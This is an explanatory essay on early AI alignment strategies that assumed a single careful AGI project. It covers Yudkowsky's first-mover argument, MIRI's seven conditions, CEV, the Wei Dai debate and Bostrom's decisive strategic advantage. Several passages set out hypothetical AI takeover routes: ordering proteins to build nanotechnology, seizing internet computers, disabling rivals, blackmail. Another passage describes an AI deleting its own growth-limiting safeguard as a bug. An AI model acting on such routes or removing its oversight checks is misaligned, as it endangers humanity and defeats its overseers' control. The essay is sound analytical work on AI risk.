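# Early AI Alignment Plans That Assumed a Single Careful, Well-Resourced AGI Project

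## What it meant to plan for one careful project

Between about 2000 and 2021, a small number of researchers and company founders worked out plans for surviving the arrival of advanced AI. Many of these plans assumed that one project would reach artificial general intelligence before anyone else, guard its work well, take the time it needed and answer to cautious people. What that project did with its AI would then decide the outcome for everyone.

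Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. The Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit founded in 2000 and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was one of the first organisations to plan for it. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes the AI it has in mind as "smart, cross-domain, human-plus-equivalent, self-improving", and gives no date for its arrival. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, without catastrophic side effects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, used an older term, Friendly AI, for an AI whose goals are reliably good for people.

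Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. It could take days or decades, and it is "local" if it happens inside one project, a possibility that Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at book length. Lead time is how long a project could stop advancing before its nearest rival caught up. A project eighteen months ahead can spend up to eighteen months testing and redesigning its system and still finish first. A one-month lead is enough to keep a rival from catching up during a takeoff that lasts a week, but it makes little difference if takeoff lasts ten years.

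### Why the first AGI might settle everyone's future

The argument starts from an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965 and called an intelligence explosion. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes Good's idea that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then find further improvements, and would quickly far surpass human intelligence.

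Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", in Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), *Global Catastrophic Risks*, gave the fullest early account of the strategic implications. He thought a sudden jump in AI ability was most likely, for several reasons. The gap between a village idiot and Einstein looks large to people but is tiny on the scale of possible minds, so there is no special reason for an AI's progress to pause within it. Human ancestors became sharply more effective in the real world even though natural selection put roughly steady pressure on their genes. An AI that reached a certain level of competence might also take over much more hardware at once.

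His remaining reason is arithmetical. Suppose each self-improvement triggers, on average, 0.9994 further ones. The chain then dies out after about 1/(1 − 0.9994), or 1,667, improvements in total. If the figure is 1.0006 instead, the chain never has to stop, and the number of improvements per round doubles about every 1,155 rounds. A very small change in the AI's ability to improve itself could therefore separate a project that stalls from one that runs away, and outside observers might see little warning. The arithmetic shows that smooth progress in the inputs is compatible with a sudden break in the results, but it doesn't show that real AI systems have such a threshold, or that the ratio would stay above one as the easy improvements ran out.

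Yudkowsky also argued that a fast mind would not have to rely on slow human labor to act in the physical world. The quickest neurons fire about a thousand times a second, and he saw no physical obstacle to a brain that computed a million times faster than a human one. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. In one route to physical power that he sketched, it would work out how proteins fold, email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, persuade or pay one person to mix the vials, and use the result to build successively better molecular machines. He guessed that the whole sequence would take about a week, and said it was only something he had thought of.

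He concluded from this that there could be a first-mover effect, in which the outcome for everyone depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first crosses some key threshold. The effect requires that the first AI past the threshold be able to wipe out the human species if it is unFriendly. It also requires that a Friendly AI that gets there first be able to stop a hostile AI from arising or doing harm, or secure humanity's survival in some other way.

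Crossing any of several thresholds could give the first AI a decisive lead. In one of the chapter's scenarios, an AI improves itself to superintelligence within weeks, and other projects are too few and too far behind to respond. In another, two AIs are nearly level, but one solves protein folding three days before its rival and gets working nanotechnology six hours before it, which is enough time to disable the rival's research. In a third, the first AI takes over the internet's computers, keeps them from everyone else, and then slows other projects through economic dominance, covert action or blackmail. Yudkowsky's precedent was *Homo sapiens*, which gained a slight evolutionary lead over chimpanzees and ended up with all of the technology.

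In the six-hour case, a project might win with a lead of only a few hours, which is nowhere near enough time to check whether its AI is safe. A close race could therefore produce a decisive winner even though no project had time for alignment, so a plan for one careful project needs a lead of months or years.

### Who has to cooperate

Yudkowsky's chapter sorts proposals for reducing risk by how many people must go along with them. A unanimous strategy fails catastrophically if a single person or small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group, such as a country's voters or the countries in the United Nations, to act in a certain way. A local strategy needs only enough concentrated will, talent and money to complete a specific task.

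He dismissed unanimous strategies as unworkable. He thought majoritarian ones sometimes succeed, but only after decades, and only with luck and a public willing to listen. They also look more reliable than they are because history books record the movements that won. He considered local strategies ordinarily the most plausible. Raising one hundred million dollars is hard, he argued, but it is vastly easier than bringing about a global political change, even though such change is possible.

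The same division explains why these planners put so little effort into stopping AI. Speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy, since one group can do it alone. Slowing a dangerous technology takes a majority. Halting it tends to require everyone, because a single laboratory that continues undoes the restraint of the rest. This last claim assumes that many groups could build the technology. If only four companies in two countries could, a halt would require few parties to agree and would look more like an ordinary treaty problem.

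A planner cannot simply pick the most convenient strategy, because which strategies can work depends on the balance of power between safe and unsafe AI systems. Yudkowsky held that this balance is a fact about AI that people cannot choose. He described four possibilities.

| If the first powerful AI, or a single later one, is unFriendly | What Friendly AIs can do | What survival then requires |
|---|---|---|
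| The first cannot do catastrophic damage by itself | A majority of them can protect people from a few unFriendly AIs | Most builders get it right |
| The first cannot do catastrophic damage by itself | Just one, working with human institutions, can hold off any number of unFriendly AIs | One builder gets it right at some point |
| The first past a key threshold can wipe out humanity | The first past the threshold can keep hostile AIs from arising or doing harm | The first builder gets it right on the first try |
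| A single one can destroy humanity even against Friendly AIs | None can stop researchers from building one AI after another | Every builder gets it right, forever |

The bottom row is hopeless because, as he put it, if you deal enough cards from a deck, the ace of clubs turns up. Deliberately building AIs with limited abilities has the same weakness, unless they can somehow defeat unlimited AIs or prevent them from being built. The top row is the most familiar, since it resembles human society before nuclear and biological weapons, when most people cooperated and the rest could do only limited damage. In that case, it might be enough to have laws that required researchers to report their safety methods or punished those whose AIs caused harm.

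Yudkowsky planned for what he called the difficult local scenario, in which the first AI must be Friendly. Planning for a single project comes from this scenario. If there is a first-mover effect, one group has to solve the problem once, before anyone else builds AI to a lower standard, and nobody has to persuade the world's governments or make every laboratory safe. But that group faces what he called a technical challenge "of extreme difficulty", and it gets no second attempt.

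He thought sudden jumps were likely, but he also argued that planning for them was the cautious choice. A strategy designed for slow-growing AI would fail catastrophically if a first-mover effect turned out to exist, whereas safety work designed for a sudden jump should still hold if progress was gradual. If no jumps came, planners could switch to helping a majority of AIs turn out Friendly, and the earlier technical work would still be useful.

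The bridge comparison works reasonably well for safety techniques. It's a weaker defence of the whole strategy, because trying to be first also changes what other people do. Wei Dai, who had argued against the institute's plan since 2004, makes this objection in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). He argues that the plan predictably drew others into the race and made people less willing to listen to calls for a pause. Some who replied to him doubted that the plan, rather than years of public talk about powerful AI, had that effect. Either way, a slow takeoff would not remove the harms of a race.

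Raising a hundred million dollars is easier than reaching a global agreement, but the comparison also leaves open whether that sum, or any sum a single group could raise, is enough to build a safe AGI first. A local strategy replaces a political problem with a technical and organisational one, which is an improvement only if one project can meet a demanding set of conditions.

### Seven assumptions

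MIRI (2017) spelled out many of those conditions in the strategy section of a fundraising appeal. It reasoned backwards from a good long-run future, asking at each step what would most likely have come just before. This led it to an "operationally adequate" project, one with enough security, secrecy, trustworthy command, good purpose, alignment skill and resources to be trusted with the job. Together, MIRI's account and Yudkowsky's chapter yield seven assumptions that tend to underlie plans for a single careful project.

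- A large lead: the project can stop advancing for a long while and still be first. MIRI wanted a lead that would let the developers spend "a substantial amount of time on safety measures".
- Ample time: AGI is far enough off for alignment research to come before it. A project could be years ahead of every rival and still reach AGI before it knew how to align one. MIRI expected that most approaches to AGI would need delays of several years to make safe after the fact.
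- Strong security and secrecy: the project keeps out thieves and spies, and its own staff do not spread its ideas, code and results. If either fails, rivals inherit the lead.
- Cautious command: the people in charge want to serve the common good, will stop when stopping is right, and have the authority to make the stop hold.
- Sufficient resources: the project can pay for the talent and computing power to reach AGI, and for the safety work on top.
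- A technical understanding good enough to align the system: MIRI asked that developers be able to explain which problem each part of the system is working on and how the parts interact, and to state and check every assumption behind their claim that it is safe.
- One action that ends the danger: a safe AGI does not by its mere existence prevent the next project from building an unsafe one, so the first project must do something with it that does, which MIRI's writers came to call a pivotal act.

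In December 2017 MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all of its conditions, though it saw various ways that one might.

A plan can mention an assumption without depending on it. An assumption is load-bearing if removing it makes the plan fail unless something else takes its place. Takeoff speed illustrates the difference. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2008) called Yudkowsky's claims about how fast an AI could take over the world implausible, but still considered his chapter probably the most important in the 2008 book. The argument requires only that being first brings an important advantage, which depends only weakly on how fast AI improves. Even if the week-long route to nanotechnology is fantasy, an AI that takes two years to gain control of some unique resource could still shut out its rivals, so the case for getting the first one right survives. But if being first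 brings no lasting advantage, one group's success protects nobody from the next group's failure, and the plan fails unless a replacement is ready, such as Yudkowsky's fallback of making most AIs Friendly.

The assumption of a single project depends weakly on takeoff speed, because speed affects whether the first mover can keep its lead. According to *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a slower takeoff gives institutions more warning of problems and more help from AI systems in solving them. Governments and rival companies with two years to react may not let one project keep its advantage.

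The seven also depend on one another. Secrecy matters largely because it protects the lead, and the lead matters because it gives the project time for technical work, provided its leaders are cautious enough to use the time that way. Strength in one can sometimes make up for weakness in another. For example, a project that already understood its system thoroughly could manage with a shorter lead. But even a long lead doesn't help if the leaders use it to make the system more powerful.

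### Six plans

The plans date from 2001 to 2018 and differ in who would build the AGI and what it was for. The mood had changed by April 2022, when Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

- The Singularity Institute intended to build a Friendly AI itself, an aim that Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), turned into a proposed design and Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, supplied with a goal for the AI to pursue.
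- The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), asked when the first project's lead would become a "decisive strategic advantage", large enough to let it dominate the world, and argued for collaboration in place of a race.
- DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010, tried to lead the whole field while keeping control over its AGI independent of commercial owners.
- OpenAI, in its 2018 charter, promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first.
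- MIRI, in a strategy it made public in 2017, hoped that some careful project would build a minimal aligned AGI, with only the abilities needed to end the period in which anyone's new AGI could cause a catastrophe.
- Yudkowsky, also in 2017, set out six requirements that a project would have to meet before anyone should trust it with that task.

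## The Singularity Institute's plan to build Friendly AI itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000. The institute listed its main purpose on its tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" and kept that wording through 2006, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It changed its name to MIRI in 2013.

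At first the founders wanted to speed AI up because they assumed that a mind smarter than any human would also be more moral than any human. Yudkowsky gave up this view in stages. By June 2001, when he published *Creating Friendly AI*, he accepted that someone had to design an AI to be benevolent, but he still wanted to press ahead as fast as possible. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) dates the real break to late 2002, when he concluded that the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have been deadly if they had worked at all. He had also built careful arguments for going ahead without full knowledge, and he saw that good arguments would not have saved anyone. His new rule was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

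Around 2003 the institute made alignment its central problem. It still intended to build an AI, but planned to work out how to make one safe before writing the code.

### Keeping a self-improving AI in step with its programmers

The 2001 design was based on the view that nobody could control a much smarter mind by force. Yudkowsky therefore ruled out any safety method that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such methods might work for a while but would then fail completely. The AI had to want to be Friendly and keep wanting this as it rewrote its own code.

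The danger was that the AI might improve faster than its programmers could check it. His remedy was a "controlled ascent", in which the AI slows down and waits for them. Suppose a program normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself in a day. A counter adds up the improvements that no programmer has yet approved, and it works like this:

- At 10,000 unapproved improvements, the programmers get a warning.
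- At 50,000, the program stops trying to improve itself but stays awake.
- At 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down.

The counter has to run at every improvement, because Yudkowsky thought a fast machine might improve a great deal in an hour. He called the safeguard a makeshift. It would miss a takeoff made up of a few very large improvements, or an AI that reached general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. Once an AI could read all of its own code, it might also remove the counter as a bug. From then on, the safeguard would work only if the AI agreed with it, perhaps because it believed that too much growth without outside guidance could make it unFriendly.

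The pause also had to be short, because a careless rival could overtake the project during a long controlled ascent. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the ascent to take little time compared with the usual differences in speed between AI projects. So even in 2001, how much checking a careful team could do depended on its lead.

### What the AI would do with its power

Yudkowsky wanted to build what researchers later called a sovereign AI, one that acts on humanity's behalf using its own judgement, without further instruction. In 2001 he expected such an AI to become something like an operating system for the solar system, an outcome he called the Sysop Scenario. It would develop nanotechnology as quickly as possible, enhance itself, and then let every living person either stay on Earth or move their mind into a computer and receive a six-billionth share of the solar system. After that it would mostly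 leave people alone, but would step in if anyone tried to attack others or create minds to torture.

He thought one underlying system was likely because separate communities, each run by its own AI, would eventually include an aggressor. If defences turned out to be unbreakable, a cruel ruler could torture trillions of victims and nobody could intervene. But he left the decision to the AI. If someone showed that a single underlying system would not prevent these harms, a Friendly AI would have no reason to create one.

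By 2004 he wanted the AI to begin by asking what humanity wanted. Yudkowsky distinguished a person's decision from their volition. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, and his volition, in this sense, is box B. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same idea to everyone at once. A sovereign AI running it would go through roughly these steps:

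1. It models the minds of living people, in as much detail as the later steps need.
2. It works out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. If Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified at the plan once his hatred faded, the AI does not count the murder as part of his volition.
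3. It estimates how far to trust each result. "Spread" is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, "muddle" is how much it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now.
4. It looks for wishes that agree across humanity. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a firm preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%.
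5. It acts where wishes agree. It needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about, and where people's wishes diverge it leaves their options open. If the whole result is too chaotic, it does not guess, but calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down.
6. It asks what code humanity would want it to run, and replaces itself with that. The replacement might be another AI, a constitution or nothing at all.

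The last step mattered most to him. CEV was a way of asking for a solution, so the programmers only needed a starting process good enough to find a better one. Partway through writing the essay, he decided that the rules in steps 4 and 5 might not belong in the starting process, because they could make it too hard for humanity to agree to replace them.

This reasoning also led him to favor collective wishes over individual ones. He had once been a libertarian who ruled out even the smallest effect on a person without their consent. But if the AI gave each person their own wish, the programmers would have to settle forever who counted as a person and how people's wishes interacted. A collective process could later choose to become an individual one, but not the reverse.

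The programmers could stop the AI but not direct it ("Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not"). They might also appoint a Last Judge, one broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Judging would be hard, since any future with real moral progress would contain something that horrified people today, much as the America of 2000 would have shocked most people in 1800. If the answer was no, the team could try a different starting process, but Yudkowsky would allow only about three attempts, because going through sixteen would amount to picking the future they liked best. Choosing among three options would give the programmers log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future.

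Yudkowsky accepted that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) could go badly even if it worked as designed. If 80% of people turned out to be selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He called this a real possibility but refused to write a bill of rights into the starting process, because the programmers would then be ruling everyone else. He also expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

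### Why a small team seemed enough

The institute's case for building Friendly AI itself depended on safety adding little work. In 2001 Yudkowsky estimated that making an AI Friendly would take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as building the rest of it. A project that skipped safety would therefore gain little, and differences in talent and funding would matter more.

He thought talent mattered most while computers were weak. The intelligence needed to create AI, in his view, started far above human level and fell slowly as computing power grew. The first project to succeed would therefore be the one with the best researchers, who were also the most likely to understand Friendliness. As hardware improved further, less able groups could build AI without understanding it, but Friendliness would be no easier to achieve. He concluded that a careful team should finish soon after AI first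 became possible.

He described a case in which this argument fails. With vast computing power, methods that search blindly for something that works, such as simulated evolution, could match or beat deliberate design. Safety would then take up most of the programmers' effort, and a project that cheated on it would win. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects under those conditions, but not a hundred. Modern AI looks more like this case than the one he planned for, since companies train their systems with enormous amounts of computing power and then struggle to understand them.

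CEV made a small team seem more acceptable as well as more capable. If the AI was going to act on humanity's extrapolated wishes, its programmers did not need to be unusually wise. Yudkowsky called them "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. To find a fair procedure, he asked what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers to do if they were building the first superintelligence. He would tell them to extrapolate what everyone wanted and not to write in their own beliefs, so he tried to follow the same advice.

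The alternatives seemed to him worse or out of reach. He did not think a law could both guarantee a Friendly AI and let a court check whether a project had complied, and he expected Congress to pass unworkable rules based on science fiction. He thought a ban would give the lead to states and groups that cared less about safety. The idea of raising human intelligence before building AI appealed to him, but in December 2002 he said a serious attempt would need at least a hundred million dollars a year, which nobody was offering.

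Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, raised an objection in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that solving Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would miss important things and take longer than building the first powerful AGI. A team that insisted on doing safety first was therefore unlikely to build AGI first. One reply was that reaching AGI sooner is pointless if you don't know that the result will be good. That is a reason not to launch an unsafe system, but it doesn't stop someone else from launching one. If Legg was right about how long safety would take, the institute's plan needed either a very large lead or a rival willing to use its results.

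### Whether the institute really meant to do it

By 2025, some people who had worked closely with MIRI doubted that building an AGI had ever been its plan. The discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* brought together much of the evidence.

Yudkowsky gives the clearest statement of the plan in a video first hosted online in 2011. He says his job is to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then build one, and he sums up the institute's reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." In a 2013 conversation about strategy, he said he had never had much hope of handing research results to some random AGI project thirty years later. He wanted to gather people who would do the work, though he added that it did not have to happen at MIRI itself.

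The institute's formal mission became more cautious that year. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, described the new wording as a compromise between himself and Yudkowsky. Under it, MIRI would do research, raise awareness, advise others and, "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". Muehlhauser hoped MIRI would never need to take that last step. He also wrote that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI itself, or a functional equivalent, creating Friendly AI.

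Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, remembers MIRI's aims differently. He spent several hours a week with its researchers for about a decade and saw three main aims: to make technical progress on alignment, to create a large public field that could help solve it, and to improve the judgement of the people who would make the important decisions. He objected especially to Wei Dai's original description of the plan as building an AI "to take over the world", and Wei Dai changed the phrase to "world-altering". Habryka sees a very large moral difference between planning to do such a thing yourself and saying what some legitimate group ought to do if it is going to build AGI anyway.

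These accounts mostly describe different years. The tax forms, the video and the 2013 statements are good evidence that, until about 2013, the institute meant to build an AGI or to be at the core of the group that did. Habryka's experience begins around the time MIRI was moving from a sovereign AI to a more limited, task-directed one. Wei Dai also suspects that staff members had different intentions, and that Yudkowsky was both the most eager to build something and the most influential. None of the evidence shows that MIRI came close to having an AGI to launch.

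### Wei Dai's case against the plan

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, suggested in 2004 that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and studying other routes, such as using technology to raise human intelligence. The institute later dropped its plan, mainly because alignment proved so difficult. In late 2025, Dai argued in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that the plan would have been bad even if alignment had been easy.

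One of Wei Dai's reasons is that MIRI was making up its own metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what morality is and what could make a moral claim true. CEV contains an answer, roughly that the right thing to do is whatever people would conclude after enough reflection. Wei Dai thinks it is reckless to put a contested philosophical theory into a superintelligence under a deadline, especially if most professional philosophers reject it. Yudkowsky had tried to allow for his own mistakes, and he expected the extrapolation to find any moral argument that would convince everyone who heard it with an open mind. But he conceded that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final answers, so a philosophical mistake at the start could last. Someone in the discussion replied that academic philosophy might be too broken to defer to, but even if it is, that gives no reason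 to trust one small group's theory instead.

His strongest argument, I think, concerns safety problems that a team does not notice.

A small team could never be justifiably confident that it had found every such problem, even if none existed. The plan was therefore either pointless, because a team careful enough to see this would never launch, or reckless, because the team would launch anyway.

He compares this with cryptography. Researchers have published algorithms and protocols with proofs of their security, and the whole field has had the chance and the incentive to find flaws. Some still turned out to be insecure years later because the proof relied on a false assumption, such as one about what an attacker could do. Cryptography is a simpler and much better understood problem than alignment, and it has had decades of public review, which a closed team working quickly and in secret would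 not have.

One participant answered that this argument is too broad, because experts do build systems that are probably quite secure and can say which attacks their guarantees cover. The participant added that other people's overconfidence does not show that an expert can never know when a system is safe. Wei Dai replied that he would worry less if thousands of first-rate researchers examined a design over years or decades, as they do when the US standards agency NIST chooses a cryptographic algorithm in an open process. The institute could not invite such a review without giving up the secrecy and speed it thought it needed.

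Wei Dai's next two objections are that, if everything else went well, a small group would at some point have the power to change or destroy the world, and that most people would not have agreed to this if they had known. Yudkowsky's off switches and his ban on steering were promises that the programmers made to themselves, and nobody outside the project could enforce them. In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that a project in the middle of a sudden takeoff should call the institute's Friendliness specialist and tell nobody else, because the news might cause a panic.

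Yudkowsky answered the question of consent by saying that CEV would carry out humanity's own will. In a mailing-list post of June 2004, he described switching on a correctly working AI as "the act of manifesting an approximation of the collective volition of extrapolated humankind". But a machine's prediction that people would agree after years of reflection is different from their actual agreement. Yudkowsky himself held that when one person tries to help another, a clear "I still disagree" should settle the matter. He made an exception for his AI because he thought it could avoid the self-serving errors that make such paternalism dangerous in people, but the public would have had to take that on trust.

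Wei Dai's remaining charge, that the plan drew others into a race, rests partly on DeepMind's history. Legg first came across the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who argued the other side in the same discussion, doubts that the institute's attempt to build an AI had much effect, since DeepMind's founders probably expected MIRI to fail and took a very different technical approach. He thinks Yudkowsky's public talk may well have sped up AI, though it also helped create the field of alignment. The examples fit Byrnes's account better, because neither the talk nor the introduction depended on the institute having a plan to build AGI.

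Byrnes accepts that the other four faults are serious, but he thinks almost any project that builds superintelligence will share them. He argues that even a large international laboratory would have to choose a theory of ethics, would miss hidden problems, and would put a few people in a position to seize power. It would probably also act without the world's agreement, because someone else would go first if it waited. He called his reply about 75% honest opinion and 25% devil's advocacy.

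His argument depends on the belief that superintelligence needs ideas more than computing power, so that somebody will eventually build it whatever governments do. If it needs vast data centres, governments can find and control them, and delay becomes a more serious alternative. The faults can also differ greatly in degree. An open project with thousands of reviewers might still miss a fatal flaw, but it would have a better chance of catching one than a dozen people working in secret.

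Wei Dai instead preferred to delay AI while using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more exceptionally intelligent people, who could then work on alignment. Byrnes is sceptical of this too. Today's geniuses mostly don't work on AI safety, and he thinks they have done more to advance dangerous AI than Friendly AI. Having more of them might just bring dangerous AI sooner. The proposal therefore relies on the delay at least as much as on the extra intelligence.

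Another defence of the plan is that a team can work on alignment without committing to launch an AI. If it doesn't find a solution, it can decline to build. The researcher Carl Shulman had argued years earlier that this was one of the main reasons to have a small team, since it could abandon a design it could not show to be safe. Habryka thinks later events supported Shulman's argument. MIRI spent several years on confidential research, concluded that it was not going to work, and stopped.

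That is evidence of restraint, but stopping was easier because MIRI's researchers could see that they had no solution. Wei Dai worries about a team that wrongly believes it has one. He thinks Yudkowsky was overconfident enough for this to happen, citing his claim to have solved metaethics and his willingness to tackle every philosophical problem in Friendly AI by himself. Wei Dai thinks the world was lucky that MIRI's ideas fell so far short, because if they had almost worked, MIRI would have had a high chance of destroying the world.

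## Bostrom on the first project's lead and the case for collaboration

The Singularity Institute's plan largely took for granted that whoever built the first self-improving AI could use it before a rival caught up. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom tried to work out when such a lead would become a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to dominate the world. A project that used this advantage to suppress its competitors would form a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. The agency could be a democratic world government, a tyranny, a dominant AI, or even a set of global norms with effective means of enforcement.

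### How a few months' lead could become decisive

Bostrom began by comparing how long takeoff lasts with how far the second project is behind the first. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before another one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together, and none will be far enough ahead to dominate. If it lasts months or years, either outcome is possible.

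To estimate the gap, he looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 4 months |
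| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 60 months |

The 36 months for the fusion bomb end in 1955, when the Soviet Union tested a full hydrogen bomb. The Soviet device from 1953 got only part of its power from fusion.

Bostrom concluded that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical. In his sample, though, three gaps are four months or less and three are at least three years. The longest is only five years, and four months is far less than the delay MIRI thought safety work would need.

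Projects that were behind often had help from spies and published research, and knowing that something was possible encouraged them to try it. Bostrom thought this help might shrink as the gap grew. The leader's methods might become too advanced for rivals to use, even if they learned about them. If an AI did most of the work, the project would also have fewer employees for a rival to bribe or hire away.

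A short lead could be enough if takeoff speeds up as it goes. Bostrom described the growth of a system's intelligence with a simple formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply most of the effort at first. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does.

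In one of his illustrations, people supply a constant effort *c*, and the system gets easier to improve in proportion to its ability *I*. At first, its ability doubles every 18 months. Once the AI also contributes to its own improvement, growth follows d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and the system is a thousand times more capable within 17.9 months. The formula gives infinite ability at 18 months, so physical limits would have to slow the process before then.

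This result depends on recalcitrance continuing to fall. If it stays constant and the AI supplies all the effort, growth is exponential, and a project that starts six months behind stays behind by the same ratio.

Bostrom also considered a year-long takeoff in which two projects start six months apart. Each needs nine months to go from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, far beyond the combined intellect of present-day humanity. When the leader finishes, the follower is six months in and still three months short of the crossover. The leader could then shut down the follower, even though their takeoffs overlapped.

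Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought a small group was unlikely to gain such an advantage. He gave his reasons in a guest contribution to Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, the notes for an online reading group on the book. He argued that new technologies usually spread because their inventors gain more by selling or leasing them widely than by keeping them to themselves, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world.

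Someone in the discussion replied that a project could steal resources instead of producing them, or would need only to overpower the world's armies. Christiano thought it much more likely that governments would seize a rich project's assets. He saw a possible exception if the relative value of different resources changed suddenly. If AI research capacity became far more valuable overnight, for example, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then hold 90% of what mattered.

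The group also argued over Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Critics pointed out that European diseases and local rebels were responsible for much of their success. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answered years later that an AGI could also exploit divisions among its opponents, perhaps by advising one side in a war.

Christiano and Bostrom agreed that a very fast and surprising jump in ability could give one project control, so they differed mainly on how likely such a jump was. Kokotajlo later argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (AI Impacts, 2019) that one project could gain control even without one.

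### What the winner would do

A project with a decisive advantage might choose not to use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to conquer the world, although Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who advocated threatening or launching a first strike. In 1946 the US government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, offering to give up its monopoly and let a United Nations agency control uranium, thorium and nuclear technology. The permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their veto in nuclear matters. Stalin saw that other countries could then easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and he refused.

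Bostrom thought human groups hold back from seizing power because people dislike staking everything on a gamble, follow moral rules, and are unsure what would happen afterwards. Conquest is also expensive, and conspirators have to fear one another. If 60 people in a group of 100 take power from the rest, 35 of the 60 might then turn on the other 25, and 20 of those 35 on the remaining 15. Everyone in the original group therefore has some reason to keep the existing rules.

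A superintelligent AI acting as a single agent might have none of these inhibitions. Human leaders might also lose some of theirs if technology let them disarm every other country without killing anyone. Bostrom concluded that a future power with superintelligence and a large enough advantage would be more likely to form a singleton than the United States was in 1945.

A singleton appeals to a cautious project mainly because, once the project has used its lead to end the competition, it can take as long as it likes to make its system safe. Ending the competition would also give whoever controlled the project power over everyone else.

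Those people might not be its engineers. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them in construction or plant operation, but they answered to the US military, the government and ultimately American voters, who were about a tenth of the world's adults. Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to takeoff. A powerful state might also steal a foreign project's work, or destroy the project if theft failed. A small private team could therefore lose control of its project well before finishing the AI, unless governments failed to notice the work, which Bostrom considered quite possible.

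### Why Bostrom wanted rivals to join forces

Bostrom's case for collaboration starts with the dangers of the race itself. A project that fears being overtaken has a reason to spend less on safety, even if the rival does not exist. The Allies hurried to build the atomic bomb because they wrongly believed that Germany might be close. If the competitors were states, the one behind might attack before it lost, and the leader might strike first in anticipation. Competition between companies would be less violent, but Bostrom thought most of the expected harm came from cutting back on precautions, which companies would also do.

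If the main competitors worked together, they could slow down with less risk of being overtaken, spend more on safety and share what they learned about controlling AI. They would probably also share the benefits more widely. Bostrom thought fairness required sharing the benefits widely, because a project that builds superintelligence puts everyone at risk, including people who never agreed to it.

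Bostrom also appealed to self-interest to argue for collaboration. If the observable universe is otherwise uninhabited, it contains more than one empty galaxy for every living person. Most people would rather be sure of one galaxy than have a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies, so they should prefer a deal that guarantees everyone a share. He admitted that the argument fails for people who care about being richer than others, and for utilitarians who think a billion galaxies can hold a billion times as many happy lives.

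Countries and companies would find it easiest to agree to collaborate while nobody knew who was going to win, but at that stage few people took superintelligence seriously. A formal project might also bring superintelligence closer. Bostrom therefore proposed starting with a moral norm, the common good principle, under which developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals".

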